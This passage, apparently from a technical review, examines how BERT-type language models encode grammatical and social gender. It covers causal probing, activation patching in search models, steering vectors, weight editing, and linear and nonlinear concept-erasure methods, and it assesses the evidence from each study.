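A test with a known correct result would be more informative than the size of a gap. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) builds such a test by rewriting Spanish sentences. A program changes the gender of a noun for a person, along with the words that agree with it, so *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer", masculine) becomes *la programadora talentosa*. The rest of the sentence stays the same, even if the result is implausible, such as a man giving birth to six babies. A Spanish speaker who checked a sample judged 76% of the gender changes correct, so the data are fairly noisy.

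Each pair of sentences gives two vectors, and the average shift is the average difference between them across all pairs. It is the mean-difference direction from the earlier formulas, except that both genders now appear in the same sentences and the vector keeps its length. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the first principal component of the paired vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

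Amini and colleagues then tested whether adding or subtracting this one vector has the same effect on predictions as changing the sentence. They masked a word in the original and rewritten sentences and recorded the probabilities that a multilingual RoBERTa gave to its whole vocabulary in each case. They then applied the average shift to the vector from the original sentence and checked how close the predictions came to those for the rewritten one. They measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. The published values exceed the measure's usual maximum of 1, so their unit is unclear, but their ratios are still informative.

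| Masked word | Difference without the shift | Difference with the shift | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as *el* or *la*) | 4.85 | 0.67 | 14% |
| Adjective | 2.29 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Noun | 3.75 | 1.53 | 41% |

The average shift reproduces most of the effect of a real change in gender. It works best for determiners, probably because the choice is largely between masculine and feminine forms of the same word. For nouns, changing the gender can also alter which people or jobs are plausible in the sentence, and a single vector added to every sentence can't reflect that. For determiners, the remaining difference had a standard deviation of 1.14, larger than its mean, so the shift must have worked much less well in some sentences than in others.

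Other results from the study suggest the same limits. In multilingual BERT, the average shift for nouns had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the shift for adjectives but only 0.58 with the shift for determiners, so no single direction fits all kinds of word. In BERT and RoBERTa, the first principal component accounted for only about 20% of the variation that gender produced in nouns' vectors. Most of the change in a noun's vector in any one sentence therefore lies outside the main direction, even though that direction accounts for much of the change in the predictions.

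Rewriting the same sentences also gave a better direction than comparing different ones. When Amini and colleagues subtracted the average for feminine nouns from the average for masculine nouns in the original text, 22% of the difference remained for determiners, 45% for adjectives and 46% for nouns. Shifts from rewritten sentences were similar across two collections of Spanish text, while directions from subtracting averages were less similar. Template sentences gave a direction with low similarity to the one from natural text.

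Most of this concerns grammatical agreement rather than stereotypes. To look for stereotypes, Amini and colleagues compared the probabilities of 30 adjectives after masculine and feminine nouns, adding together the probabilities of each adjective's two forms so that agreement would not affect the result. RoBERTa gave *hermosa* or *hermoso* ("beautiful") a higher probability after feminine nouns and *racional* ("rational") a higher probability after masculine ones. They didn't test whether the average shift reproduces these differences, so its success with articles may not extend to stereotypes.

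## Which parts of the network carry gender, and can its predictions be steered?

The average shift in the Spanish experiments reproduced much of the effect of changing a noun's gender, but it did not show which components of the network carry gender to the output. Researchers look for these by altering one component at a time. For BERT's pronoun predictions, no single component stands out, although removing the gender direction works best in layers 7 to 10. In search models built on BERT and its relatives, a few components near the output carry much of the effect of gendered words on a document's score. Adding a gender vector to these components can favour either gender, and a similar shift makes a classifier label almost every woman's biography as a man's.

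### One head or one layer at a time

Each layer of BERT-base has 12 self-attention heads, each of which weights the text's word pieces in its own way. Heads can specialise, so one head might carry most of the gender information from "nurse" to a masked pronoun. If so, removing the gender direction from that head alone should close most of the gap between "he" and "she".

Liang and colleagues removed the gender direction from each of BERT-base's 144 heads in turn. The average gap for their occupation sentences was between 1.0 and 1.4 in every case, and they conjecture that no single head is responsible for gender. The gap in the unmodified model was 1.98, so if the two measurements are comparable, removing the direction from any one head closes 30% to 50% of the gap. An effect that large is not very plausible, and the baseline in this experiment was probably different. The narrow range still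 suggests that no head matters much more than the others.

Removing the direction from one layer at a time gave a clearer pattern, with the strongest effect in layers 7 to 10. Liang and colleagues conclude that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers. However, the layers where removal works best are not necessarily the ones that hold the information. In "___ is a professor", the only clue to gender is the occupation. After removal in layer 2, the ten remaining layers can rebuild the gender component from whatever else the vectors contain about professors. In the last layers, the vector of the blank may already encode the word "he" along other directions.

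### Following gender through a search model

Whereas removal shows how a model behaves without some piece of information, activation patching copies information from the model's run on one text into its run on another. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one word, such as "women" and "men", and stores the vectors from every step. The researcher then runs the model on the first text again, but replaces one vector with its counterpart from the second. If the output moves towards the output for the second text, the replaced vector carries information about the difference between the texts.

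*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) applied this method to five search models. One is built on BERT, three on DistilBERT and one on MiniLM, another compact encoder. Each model turns the query and the document into separate vectors and scores the document's relevance by their inner product. Three of the models use the [CLS] vector to represent each text, while the other two average the vectors of all its word pieces.

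The test collection has 118 gender-neutral queries, such as "career opportunities nurse". Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has male, female and neutral versions, which makes 708 texts. The relevant document for the nursing query calls nursing a great career choice for men, for women or for "you", depending on the version. Patching requires versions of equal length, so Chen and colleagues adjusted some wording, such as changing "moms", which the models split into two pieces, to "mothers".

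Many documents had similar scores in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score lower than the neutral one, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one. The effects of male and female wording, each compared with the neutral version, correlated at 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model. Much of the difference from the neutral version therefore comes from mentioning any gender at all.

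Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a patch as

effect = (s_patched − s_low) / √(1 + (s_high − s_low)²)

where s_low and s_high are the scores of the lower- and higher-scoring versions, and s_patched is the score of the lower-scoring version after the patch. Suppose the scores are 20 and 22, and the patch raises the lower one to 21. The effect is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the scores are 20 and 20.2, a patch that raises the lower one to 20.1 also closes half the gap, but its effect is only about 0.10. The formula thus gives less weight to pairs with small gaps. Chen and colleagues interpret a value of 1 as a patch that accounts for the whole difference, but such a patch comes close to 1 only if the gap is large.

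Patches had an effect only at the gendered words and at [CLS]. At the gendered words, the effect was already present in the input vectors, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal starts there. This follows from the design, because the texts differ only in those words. The result doesn't show whether the input vector for "women" already puts a document at a disadvantage or later layers create the disadvantage.

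In the [CLS]-output model that the paper describes in detail, the effect at the gendered words faded in later layers while the effect at [CLS] grew. This makes sense, since attention has to carry the information to [CLS] before it can influence the score. In the model that averages all vectors, the effect stayed at the gendered words, which contribute to the output directly.

To find the heads involved, Chen and colleagues used path patching, which isolates the influence of one component on another. They changed the output of an earlier component, recorded how a later one responded, and then ran the model on the original text with only that response inserted. In the DistilBERT models, five heads stood out, three in the second-to-last layer and two in the last, numbered 3 and 11, which had the strongest effects. BERT's main heads were also in the last layer and numbered 3 and 11. In MiniLM,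 more heads contributed, each with a smaller effect.

BERT and DistilBERT probably match because DistilBERT began training with a selection of BERT's layers, so the corresponding heads started with the same weights. Four of the five models are therefore closely related, and MiniLM, the exception, fits the pattern least well. This makes it uncertain how far the result applies to other encoders.

### Do the same heads match query terms?

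Chen and colleagues next replaced the output of each identified head with its average over all words and documents. The gaps shrank in all three comparisons, most between the male and female versions, which confirms that the heads contribute to them. However, the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained, and in those cases the neutral word also appeared in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a text about a partner is a better match than one about a boyfriend, so its advantage is not a gender bias. When such documents were excluded, the effect was more even.

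They conclude that the heads carry both gender and a signal for matching query terms. The remaining gaps are weak evidence for this, because disabling heads that carry the matching signal should have reduced those gaps too. Other parts of the network must therefore carry much of that signal. The heads' attention weights are better evidence, because they were higher for query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones.

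Even so, the heads can't compare a document with the query, since the model encodes the two separately. They more likely pick out words central to the document's topic, which are also words people search for. Changing these heads to reduce gender bias could therefore make the search results worse. Chen and colleagues raise this concern but did not measure search quality after their changes.

### Steering the search scores

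Chen and colleagues steered the model by adding αv, a multiple of a gender vector v, while it was running. They calculated v as the average difference between the vectors for two versions of the relevant documents, and tested values of α between −5 and 5 on a random sample of 100 documents. In one experiment, they added αv to the input vectors of the gendered words. In another, they added it to the output of the main heads in the last layer, at every position in the text.

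At the last layer, the scores favoured the female versions when α was positive (5) and the male versions when it was negative (−5). At the input, the gap between male and female versions shrank towards zero with either sign. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the vector neutralised gender there or acted as noise.

A possible explanation is that BERT-type models repeatedly rescale each vector to a standard size. Suppose, for simplicity, that "men" has the vector (1, 1) and "women" has (1, −1), so v = (0, 2). Adding 5v gives (1, 11) and (1, 9). Rescaled to length 1, these become about (0.09, 1.00) and (0.11, 0.99), which are almost identical. Adding −5v gives (1, −9) and (1, −11), which are just as close after rescaling. A large shift in either direction therefore leaves little difference between the rescaled vectors, so both versions receive similar scores.

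If this explanation is right, a random vector of the same length should shrink the gap too. Chen and colleagues report no such control, so their result does not show that the gender vector has a special role at the input.

The result for the last layer is harder to explain. Let q be the query vector. If steering only added αv to the vectors of both versions of a document, each score would change by α(q·v), and the gap between them would stay the same. The gap can change only if one version is steered differently from the other, or if the remaining steps of the network respond differently to the two versions. Chen and colleagues do not specify which versions they steered. They also took v from the same document collection they used for the test, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other texts. They present the method as a proof of concept.

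### Matching means and covariances

Steering also raises the question of how far to move a vector. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, looked for the smallest change that gives two groups of texts the same average vector. Let μ_f and μ_m be the mean vectors of texts about women and men. To steer a text about a woman towards the male end, mean matching adds the difference between them:

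x′ = x + (μ_m − μ_f)

Texts about men stay as they are. The shift is the mean-difference vector at its full length, with the sign reversed. Afterwards, both groups have the same mean, which is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can recover the original gender better than by guessing. Singh and colleagues proved that, among all affine maps (which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a fixed vector), this shift makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change.

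The two groups may still differ in how their vectors spread around the mean. A second method, which Singh and colleagues call MiMiC, also matches their covariances, which describe how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

x′ = W(x − μ_f) + μ_m

W = Σ_f^(−1/2) (Σ_f^(1/2) Σ_m Σ_f^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_f^(−1/2)

Here Σ_f and Σ_m are the covariance matrices of the two groups. With one coordinate, W is the standard deviation for men divided by the one for women. Suppose women's scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, while men's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Mean matching moves a woman's score from −1 to 3. MiMiC moves it to 5, because it maps a score one standard deviation above the women's mean to one standard deviation above the men's.

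Unlike removal, both methods require knowing whether a text is about a woman or a man, since they move only one of the groups.

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on BERT-base with a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured the true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their actual occupation. The root mean square of these gaps across occupations was 0.155 without steering, 0.141 with mean matching and 0.093 with MiMiC.

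Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, obtained the opposite ranking. They steered the frozen [CLS] vectors of women's biographies towards the male end, then applied two classifiers they had trained on unmodified vectors, one for gender and one for 28 occupations. They also tested a method of their own based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and reconstructs it. Training pushes gender out of the compressed version, and gender is supplied separately for the reconstruction. To steer a woman's biography, they reconstruct its vector with the label "male".

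| Method | Steered vectors classified as male | Occupation predicted correctly | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | 99.97% | 78.18% | 0.109 |
| MiMiC | 99.86% | 73.95% | 0.154 |
| Autoencoder | 99.92% | 78.20% | 0.105 |

The rankings probably differ because Singh and colleagues trained their occupation classifier on the steered vectors, so it could adapt to them. Simai and colleagues kept theirs fixed, as a developer would when adding steering to an existing system. MiMiC stretches the vectors as well as shifting them, and a fixed classifier cannot adjust to this. The fixed classifier predicted 80.53% of occupations correctly on unmodified vectors, so mean matching and the autoencoder reduced accuracy only slightly. Simai and colleagues do not report this classifier's gap without steering, so their results rank the methods but do not show how much any of them reduced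 the gap.

The gender classifier labelled only 0.7% of the women's biographies as male before steering. Adding one fixed vector changed its prediction in nearly every case, even though the classifier had five hidden layers and was not limited to linear boundaries.

Steered vectors can still carry the original gender. In a separate experiment with Llama-2-7B, a text-writing model from Meta, Simai and colleagues trained new classifiers to recover the original gender from steered vectors. They were right for 78.1% of the untouched vectors and 93.8% of those shifted by mean matching. The shift seems to leave a trace, perhaps because it moves vectors to positions that ordinary text would not produce. With the autoencoder, the new classifiers were right for only 63.3% of vectors, but accuracy in predicting occupations fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

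### Turning steered vectors back into text

Steering a vector may change more than gender. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (*Intervention Lens*, 2024) trained a model to reconstruct biographies from their vectors, then gave it steered vectors to see what changed. They used the encoder GTR-base, so the details may not hold for BERT.

One of the original biographies is of Barry Wax, a lawyer who handles a variety of legal issues in Florida. After steering with MiMiC, the reconstruction is about a "Ms. Wax" whose areas of practice include employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. Some of these details may be reconstruction errors. But Avitan and colleagues also found that, in general, male versions were more likely to contain words associated with professional life. An occupation classifier could respond to such words instead of to gender itself, which makes the effect of steering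 on its predictions harder to interpret.

Steering with MiMiC changed whether human judges took a biography to be about a man or a woman. After steering, they identified 82% of women's biographies as being about men, compared with 3% of the originals, and 86% of men's biographies as being about women, compared with 10%. The judges also found the steered texts less readable than the originals when the change was from female to male, but not from male to female.

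Text reconstructed from a vector can still be gendered after linear erasure, even though a linear classifier can no longer recover gender from that vector. The judges identified 11% of women's biographies as being about men before the erasure and 66% after it. Of the remaining biographies after erasure, they identified 26% of the total as being about women and 8% as unclear. The reconstruction model may use male wording when a vector contains little information about gender.

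### A gender direction in the weights

The methods above change vectors while the model is running, so a developer has to build this extra step into every system that uses the model. GRADIEND, the method by Drechsel and Herbold, instead changes the model's weights permanently. For each sentence, such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", they calculate two gradients, one with "she" as the correct answer and one with "he". A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each weight, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

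Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels changes that both answers would require and leaves mainly those that concern gender. The result is a direction in the space of the model's weights, which has millions of dimensions, instead of a direction in the 768 dimensions of a layer. A small network learns to predict this difference from g, the gradient for the pronoun that matches the name, and it has to do so through a single number h:

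h = tanh(a·g + c)

predicted difference = hw + b

The function tanh keeps h between −1 and 1, and the network learns the vectors a, w and b and the number c. After training, h is usually close to 1 for one gender and close to −1 for the other. To change the model, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value for h and a step size α:

new weights = old weights + α(hw + b)

The signs of h and α determine whether the change makes male or female predictions more likely. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) automates the process for encoders and models that generate text.

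In BERT-base, h had a correlation of 0.957 with the gender of the pronoun. The correlation was 0.713 when the test included gradients for neutral words, for which h should be close to zero. The higher figure does not show that BERT itself can infer the gender from the sentence, because the gradient already depends on the answer and the network only has to distinguish gradients for "she" from gradients for "he".

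Drechsel and Herbold tried many combinations of h and α to balance BERT's predictions. In BERT-base, h = 0 was effective. This removes the term hw, so the change to the weights comes entirely from the constant b. The part of the network that distinguishes male from female therefore isn't needed to balance the predictions, although it is needed to choose which gender to favour.

The table shows results for BERT-base, including a version deliberately pushed towards female predictions. The ideal values are 50% for the StereoSet stereotype score and 0 for the association test, which is based on cosine similarity.

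| Measure | Original | Balanced | Pushed towards female |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score | 61.24% | 60.49% | 58.95% |
| Association test | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| StereoSet language score | 82.50% | 82.09% | 82.28% |
| Average on GLUE language tasks | 78.09% | 78.37% | 78.42% |

The balanced version hardly differs from the original. Its stereotype score fell by 0.75 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.9 points for each model, and its improvement on the association test is also within the margin of error. The version with a deliberate female bias has a better stereotype score than the balanced one, so a lower score on StereoSet doesn't necessarily mean a model treats the genders more equally. In BERT-large, balancing lowered the stereotype score more clearly, from 61.26% to 55.65%, but the association test result rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55.

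GRADIEND worked better when combined with INLP, a method that repeatedly finds gender directions in a model's vectors and removes them. Drechsel and Herbold ranked the original models and 16 debiasing variants on the two bias measures and averaged the ranks over seven models. On a scale where higher is better, the combination scored 0.88, INLP alone 0.67, GRADIEND alone 0.46 and the original models 0.17. Because these scores are based on ranks, they don't measure how much bias remained. The best variant also depends on the model. In BERT-base, further training on gender-swapped text combined with INLP lowered the stereotype score to 54.77%.

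Combining GRADIEND with INLP had small side effects on average. The StereoSet language score fell by 0.39 points, the GLUE average by 0.47 points, and the average on SuperGLUE, a harder set of language tasks, by 1.72 points.

Changing the weights after fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. Drechsel and Herbold fine-tuned BERT-base on a SuperGLUE task about which noun a pronoun refers to, and it answered 62.50% of the questions correctly. When they applied GRADIEND, accuracy fell to 36.54%. Several other models in the experiment scored exactly 63.46%. Since 36.54 and 63.46 add up to 100, models with either score probably gave the same answer to every question. BERT-base seems to have done this only after GRADIEND, but even its original 62.50% was slightly below the 63.46% that the better constant answer would score. The task is therefore a poor test of side effects, even for the models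 whose accuracy did not fall.

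## Is gender held in one direction or in many?

Removing one direction from BERT's vectors is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender, as long as that direction is the difference between the average female and male vectors. INLP, an earlier method, repeatedly removes the direction that best predicts gender and takes about a hundred rounds to get the same result, which suggested that gender occupied many directions. Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after the single direction is removed, and preventing this removes much more of the other information in the vectors.

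### A hundred directions or one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's weight vector w, so that the classifier gives all vectors the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the resulting vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

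Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so every round removes one more dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on static word vectors. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she". A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After ten rounds of INLP, a new classifier was right for 54.4% of the words. When they instead removed the differences between the 2016 method's ten word pairs, the classifier was right for 80.7%. For BERT, they ran 300 rounds on the [CLS] vectors of short biographies. They concluded that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

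Two years later, a group with the same first author reached a different conclusion. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proposed R-LACE, which treats removal as a contest between a classifier and a projection:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is the vector of text n, yₙ is the person's gender, θ is the classifier's weight vector and P is a projection that deletes a fixed number of directions. θ is chosen to minimize the loss, and P is chosen to maximize it. INLP deletes the direction the current classifier uses, whereas R-LACE looks for the deletion that maximizes the error of the best new classifier.

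The search is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the algorithm can't move smoothly from one to another. R-LACE therefore also allows matrices that shrink a direction without deleting it. It alternates between slightly improving the classifier and slightly improving the matrix, and returns the matrix to the allowed set after each step.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on the biographies, after compressing BERT's 768 numbers to 300 with PCA. The table shows how often a new classifier recovered the person's gender.

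| Directions removed | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| 1 with INLP | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| 100 with INLP | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| 1 with R-LACE | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| 100 with R-LACE | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| (always guessing the larger group) | 53.5% | 53.5% |

In frozen BERT, removing the first INLP direction made almost no difference to how well a classifier could predict gender, while removing a single R-LACE direction left the classifier guessing. Removing 99 more R-LACE directions did not lower its accuracy further. Removing a hundred INLP directions also left it guessing, but reduced accuracy in predicting occupations from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after removing one R-LACE direction.

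For static vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues also removed principal components of the ten pair differences, and found no significant effect on gender prediction with any number from one to ten. This is puzzling because all ten components should span the same space as the ten differences, whose removal had lowered accuracy to 80.7% in the earlier study. If the PCA centred the differences, that would explain the discrepancy, because centring subtracts their average.

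### Why the best predictor is the wrong direction to remove

The average difference matters because *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can't learn anything about gender from a set of vectors if, and only if, women's and men's vectors have the same mean. Here, "can't learn anything" means that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss, including those that logistic regression and support vector machines minimise in training.

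If the means differ by δ = μ_female − μ_male, the score x·δ is higher for women on average, by δ·δ, and a classifier can use this difference. If the means are equal, any linear score w·x + c has the same average, m, in both groups. For a convex loss, the average loss over the scores in each group is never smaller than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality), so giving everyone the score m is at least as good as using w·x + c.

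The direction that best predicts gender is usually not δ. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, with a mean of (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men, so δ = (2, 2). Within each group, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. If the groups are of equal size and normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of δ by its variance:

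w = (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5)

It relies mainly on the first coordinate, where the groups overlap less, and it is right for about 87% of people. INLP removes this direction, which leaves the following difference between the means:

(2, 2) − (5/4.25) × (2, 0.5) ≈ (−0.35, 1.41)

A new classifier can still predict gender from what is left, with about 65% accuracy. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and all the other information in the vectors. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the means equal in one round. Accuracy falls to 50%, and all information along (1, −1) remains.

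Each coordinate also predicts gender on its own, with 84% accuracy for the first and 69% for the second, although the two are perpendicular. Removing (1, 1) stops both from predicting gender. Every direction that isn't perpendicular to δ contains some gender information, so the many perpendicular directions INLP finds that predict gender don't show that all of them have to be removed.

In a version of this argument in the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the best direction to remove for linear regression on centred data is Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the text vectors and y lists the gender labels. With two groups, Xᵀy is a multiple of δ. INLP's first direction is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which corresponds to (2, 0.5) in the example. Ravfogel and colleagues found no formula for the best direction in classification, so they used the search, but the equal-means theorem makes the search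 unnecessary there too.

### Removing the difference between the means

The simplest method that satisfies the theorem is the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, which applies the usual removal formula once, along δ. With balanced groups and equal weights, DensRay removes the same direction, but a support vector machine generally does not.

On the static vectors, one mean projection reduced gender prediction accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to reach the same level. The mean projection also disturbed the vectors less. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words (120 in all), and 8 changed with the mean projection, compared with 43 with INLP.

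After 35 rounds of INLP, the similarity between word vectors agreed better with human judgements, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. This improvement seems to come from reducing the number of dimensions, regardless of which ones are removed, rather than from removing subtler traces of gender that the mean projection missed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by following one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. Over 500 runs, the correlation averaged 0.478, and INLP's result was within the normal range for these runs.

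The comparison of English and French gender directions in multilingual BERT used the same iterative procedure. If later rounds mostly pick up gender information left over from inefficient removal in earlier rounds, the low similarity between the later English and French directions is weak evidence that each language has its own gender directions.

The mean projection makes the means equal, but it isn't the gentlest way of doing so. The LEACE method, from the paper that contains the theorem, uses the covariance matrix Σ and the mean μ of all the vectors:

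x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The factor Σ^(−1/2) rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the component along the rescaled mean difference, Σ^(−1/2)δ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

The fraction uses the best classifier's direction, w, to estimate how strongly gendered the vector is, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. In the example, μ is zero, w again points along (2, 0.5), and w·δ is 5. A vector at (1, 3) has a score of 3.5, so the fraction is 3.5/5 = 0.7. LEACE subtracts 0.7 × (2, 2) and leaves (−0.4, 1.6), while the mean projection subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (−1, 1). LEACE changes the vector less because most of the vector's large second coordinate is probably ordinary variation, not gender.

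The squared change, averaged over everyone in the example, is 3.6 with LEACE and 4.5 with the mean projection. No other affine map that makes the means equal has a smaller average squared change than LEACE. Mean matching requires knowing whether a new text is about a woman or a man, but LEACE and the mean projection don't.

LEACE and one round of INLP both leave every vector in the example at right angles to w, but they move the vectors in different directions. INLP moves them along w, so the group means still differ afterward, while LEACE brings the means together by moving the vectors along δ. "The gender direction" can therefore refer to either the direction that best reveals gender (w) or the direction in which the groups differ on average (δ). These coincide only in special cases, such as when the vectors within each group vary equally in all directions.

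### Where the linear guarantee stops

The theorem applies to the data used to compute the means. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a classifier's failure on those data is not evidence about new texts, because the method guarantees that failure. The means should be stable when computed from hundreds of thousands of biographies, but they may not be when computed from a few dozen gendered words.

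Equal means for everyone also don't imply equal means within an occupation. Suppose that 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and that the numbers are reversed for 100 men. If women and men had the same mean within each job, N for nurses and S for surgeons, their overall means would be

women: 0.8N + 0.2S

men: 0.2N + 0.8S

These differ by 0.6(N − S), so they are equal only if N = S, in which case a linear classifier can't tell nurses from surgeons. An erasure that makes the overall means equal but preserves the difference between the jobs must therefore leave a gender difference within at least one job. He and colleagues proved this for any two-valued task and attribute that are associated. They also found such differences in vectors that four image models produced for photographs of faces.

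In the INLP paper's experiments on biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, so that the method would also remove gender within occupations. Their 300 rounds on BERT therefore had a harder goal than R-LACE's single direction, and the two numbers are not directly comparable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had the same goal when they tested their method on the biographies, and computed a separate mean difference for each of the 28 occupations. Removing gender within occupations can require many directions, though no more than 28 are needed to make the means equal within every occupation.

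The guarantee also covers only losses, so a particular cut-off can still predict gender better than chance. Suppose that after erasure all women have a score of 0, while half of the men have a score of −3 and the other half 3. Both groups have a mean of 0, so logistic regression gives everyone the same prediction. Yet a cut-off at 1.5, with higher scores counted as male, classifies all the women and half of the men correctly, which is 75% of the total if the groups are equal in size. Standard training wouldn't find this cut-off.

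### Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender

In the same example, a classifier can identify everyone's gender from the absolute value of the score. Making the means equal does not remove differences in spread or shape, and even a small neural network can use them.

On static vectors, linear classifiers could only guess gender after R-LACE, but a network with one hidden layer of 128 units still predicted it with more than 90% accuracy. Similar networks reached 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after one mean projection, so removing 34 more directions gave no better protection against a nonlinear classifier.

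Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to extend R-LACE to nonlinear classifiers with kernels. A kernel is a similarity measure that lets a linear method draw curved boundaries of a particular type. The researchers removed gender from static vectors using one kernel, then tested whether classifiers with the same or a different kernel could recover it.

Removing gender with a kernel protected moderately well against classifiers that used the same kernel. With a polynomial kernel, for example, accuracy fell from above 99% to an average of 59%. But a polynomial classifier with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the removal had used. The network did equally well after linear removal, so kernel removal gave no extra protection against it. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped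 to find one kernel that captured gender completely, but the results contradict that hypothesis.

Another way to protect against all classifiers is to make the entire distributions of women's and men's vectors the same, and not just their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average k for pairs of women) + (average k for pairs of men) − 2 × (average k for mixed pairs)

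k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

The similarity k is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets the scale. If women's vectors lie closer to one another than to men's, the MMD is large. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Saillenfest and Lemberger average over five values of σ. They found that the search works poorly on strong linear differences, so their best version first removes these with a variant of LEACE.

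Their projection has to remove most of the space's dimensions. The table shows how well newly trained neural networks could recover gender and occupation from the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT. It includes FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that pass the vectors through a trained network.

| Method | Gender recovered | Occupation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
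| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| (always guessing the largest group) | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 150 dimensions left, gender recovery is close to chance, but the method has deleted 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions and accuracy for occupations has fallen by 14.5 points. In the linear experiment, removing one R-LACE direction reduced occupation accuracy by only 0.3 points.

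This loss is partly due to the restriction to projections. The autoencoder that Simai and colleagues also used for steering can bend the space as well as flatten it. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, gender)

where z is the compressed vector and HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that reaches zero only if z and gender are independent. A larger λ removes more gender at the cost of a less accurate reconstruction, for which gender is supplied separately.

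On BERT's biography vectors, this method reduced gender recovery to about 56% while keeping occupation accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of gender recovery, occupation accuracy was about 56% with Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, or 61% when Obliviator was given the occupation labels during erasure. The autoencoder did not use these labels, so its advantage isn't due to training on occupation prediction.

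Simai and colleagues also proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of gender, no classifier of any kind can recover gender from z, and z preserves everything else. Actual training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of all other content, which is not true of biographies. In the example with nurses and surgeons, anyone who can read the job from a vector can guess the person's gender with 80% accuracy, so a method that makes gender completely unpredictable must lose some information about jobs. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, such losses grew gradually as the dependence became stronger, and affected only content associated with gender.

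A recovery rate close to chance can also mean that the classifiers missed gender information that was still there. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations while also training it to stop a second network from detecting gender. By the end of training, the second network's accuracy was close to random, but new classifiers trained on the finished vectors recovered gender in more than 99% of cases. The nonlinear methods in the table did withstand newly trained networks, which is a stronger test, but larger networks or more training data might still recover more.

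The number of directions that contain gender therefore depends on what takes the vectors as input. Removing one direction from BERT's final vectors is enough to stop logistic regression from detecting gender, but density matching had to remove hundreds to stop a small neural network from doing so. Bhardwaj and colleagues' emotion-scoring networks had a hidden layer, so removing one direction from their input could not guarantee that they stopped using gender. The same applies to removal inside BERT, because every later layer is nonlinear and can turn differences in spread back into a difference between the means.

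## Does removing gender make decisions about people fairer?

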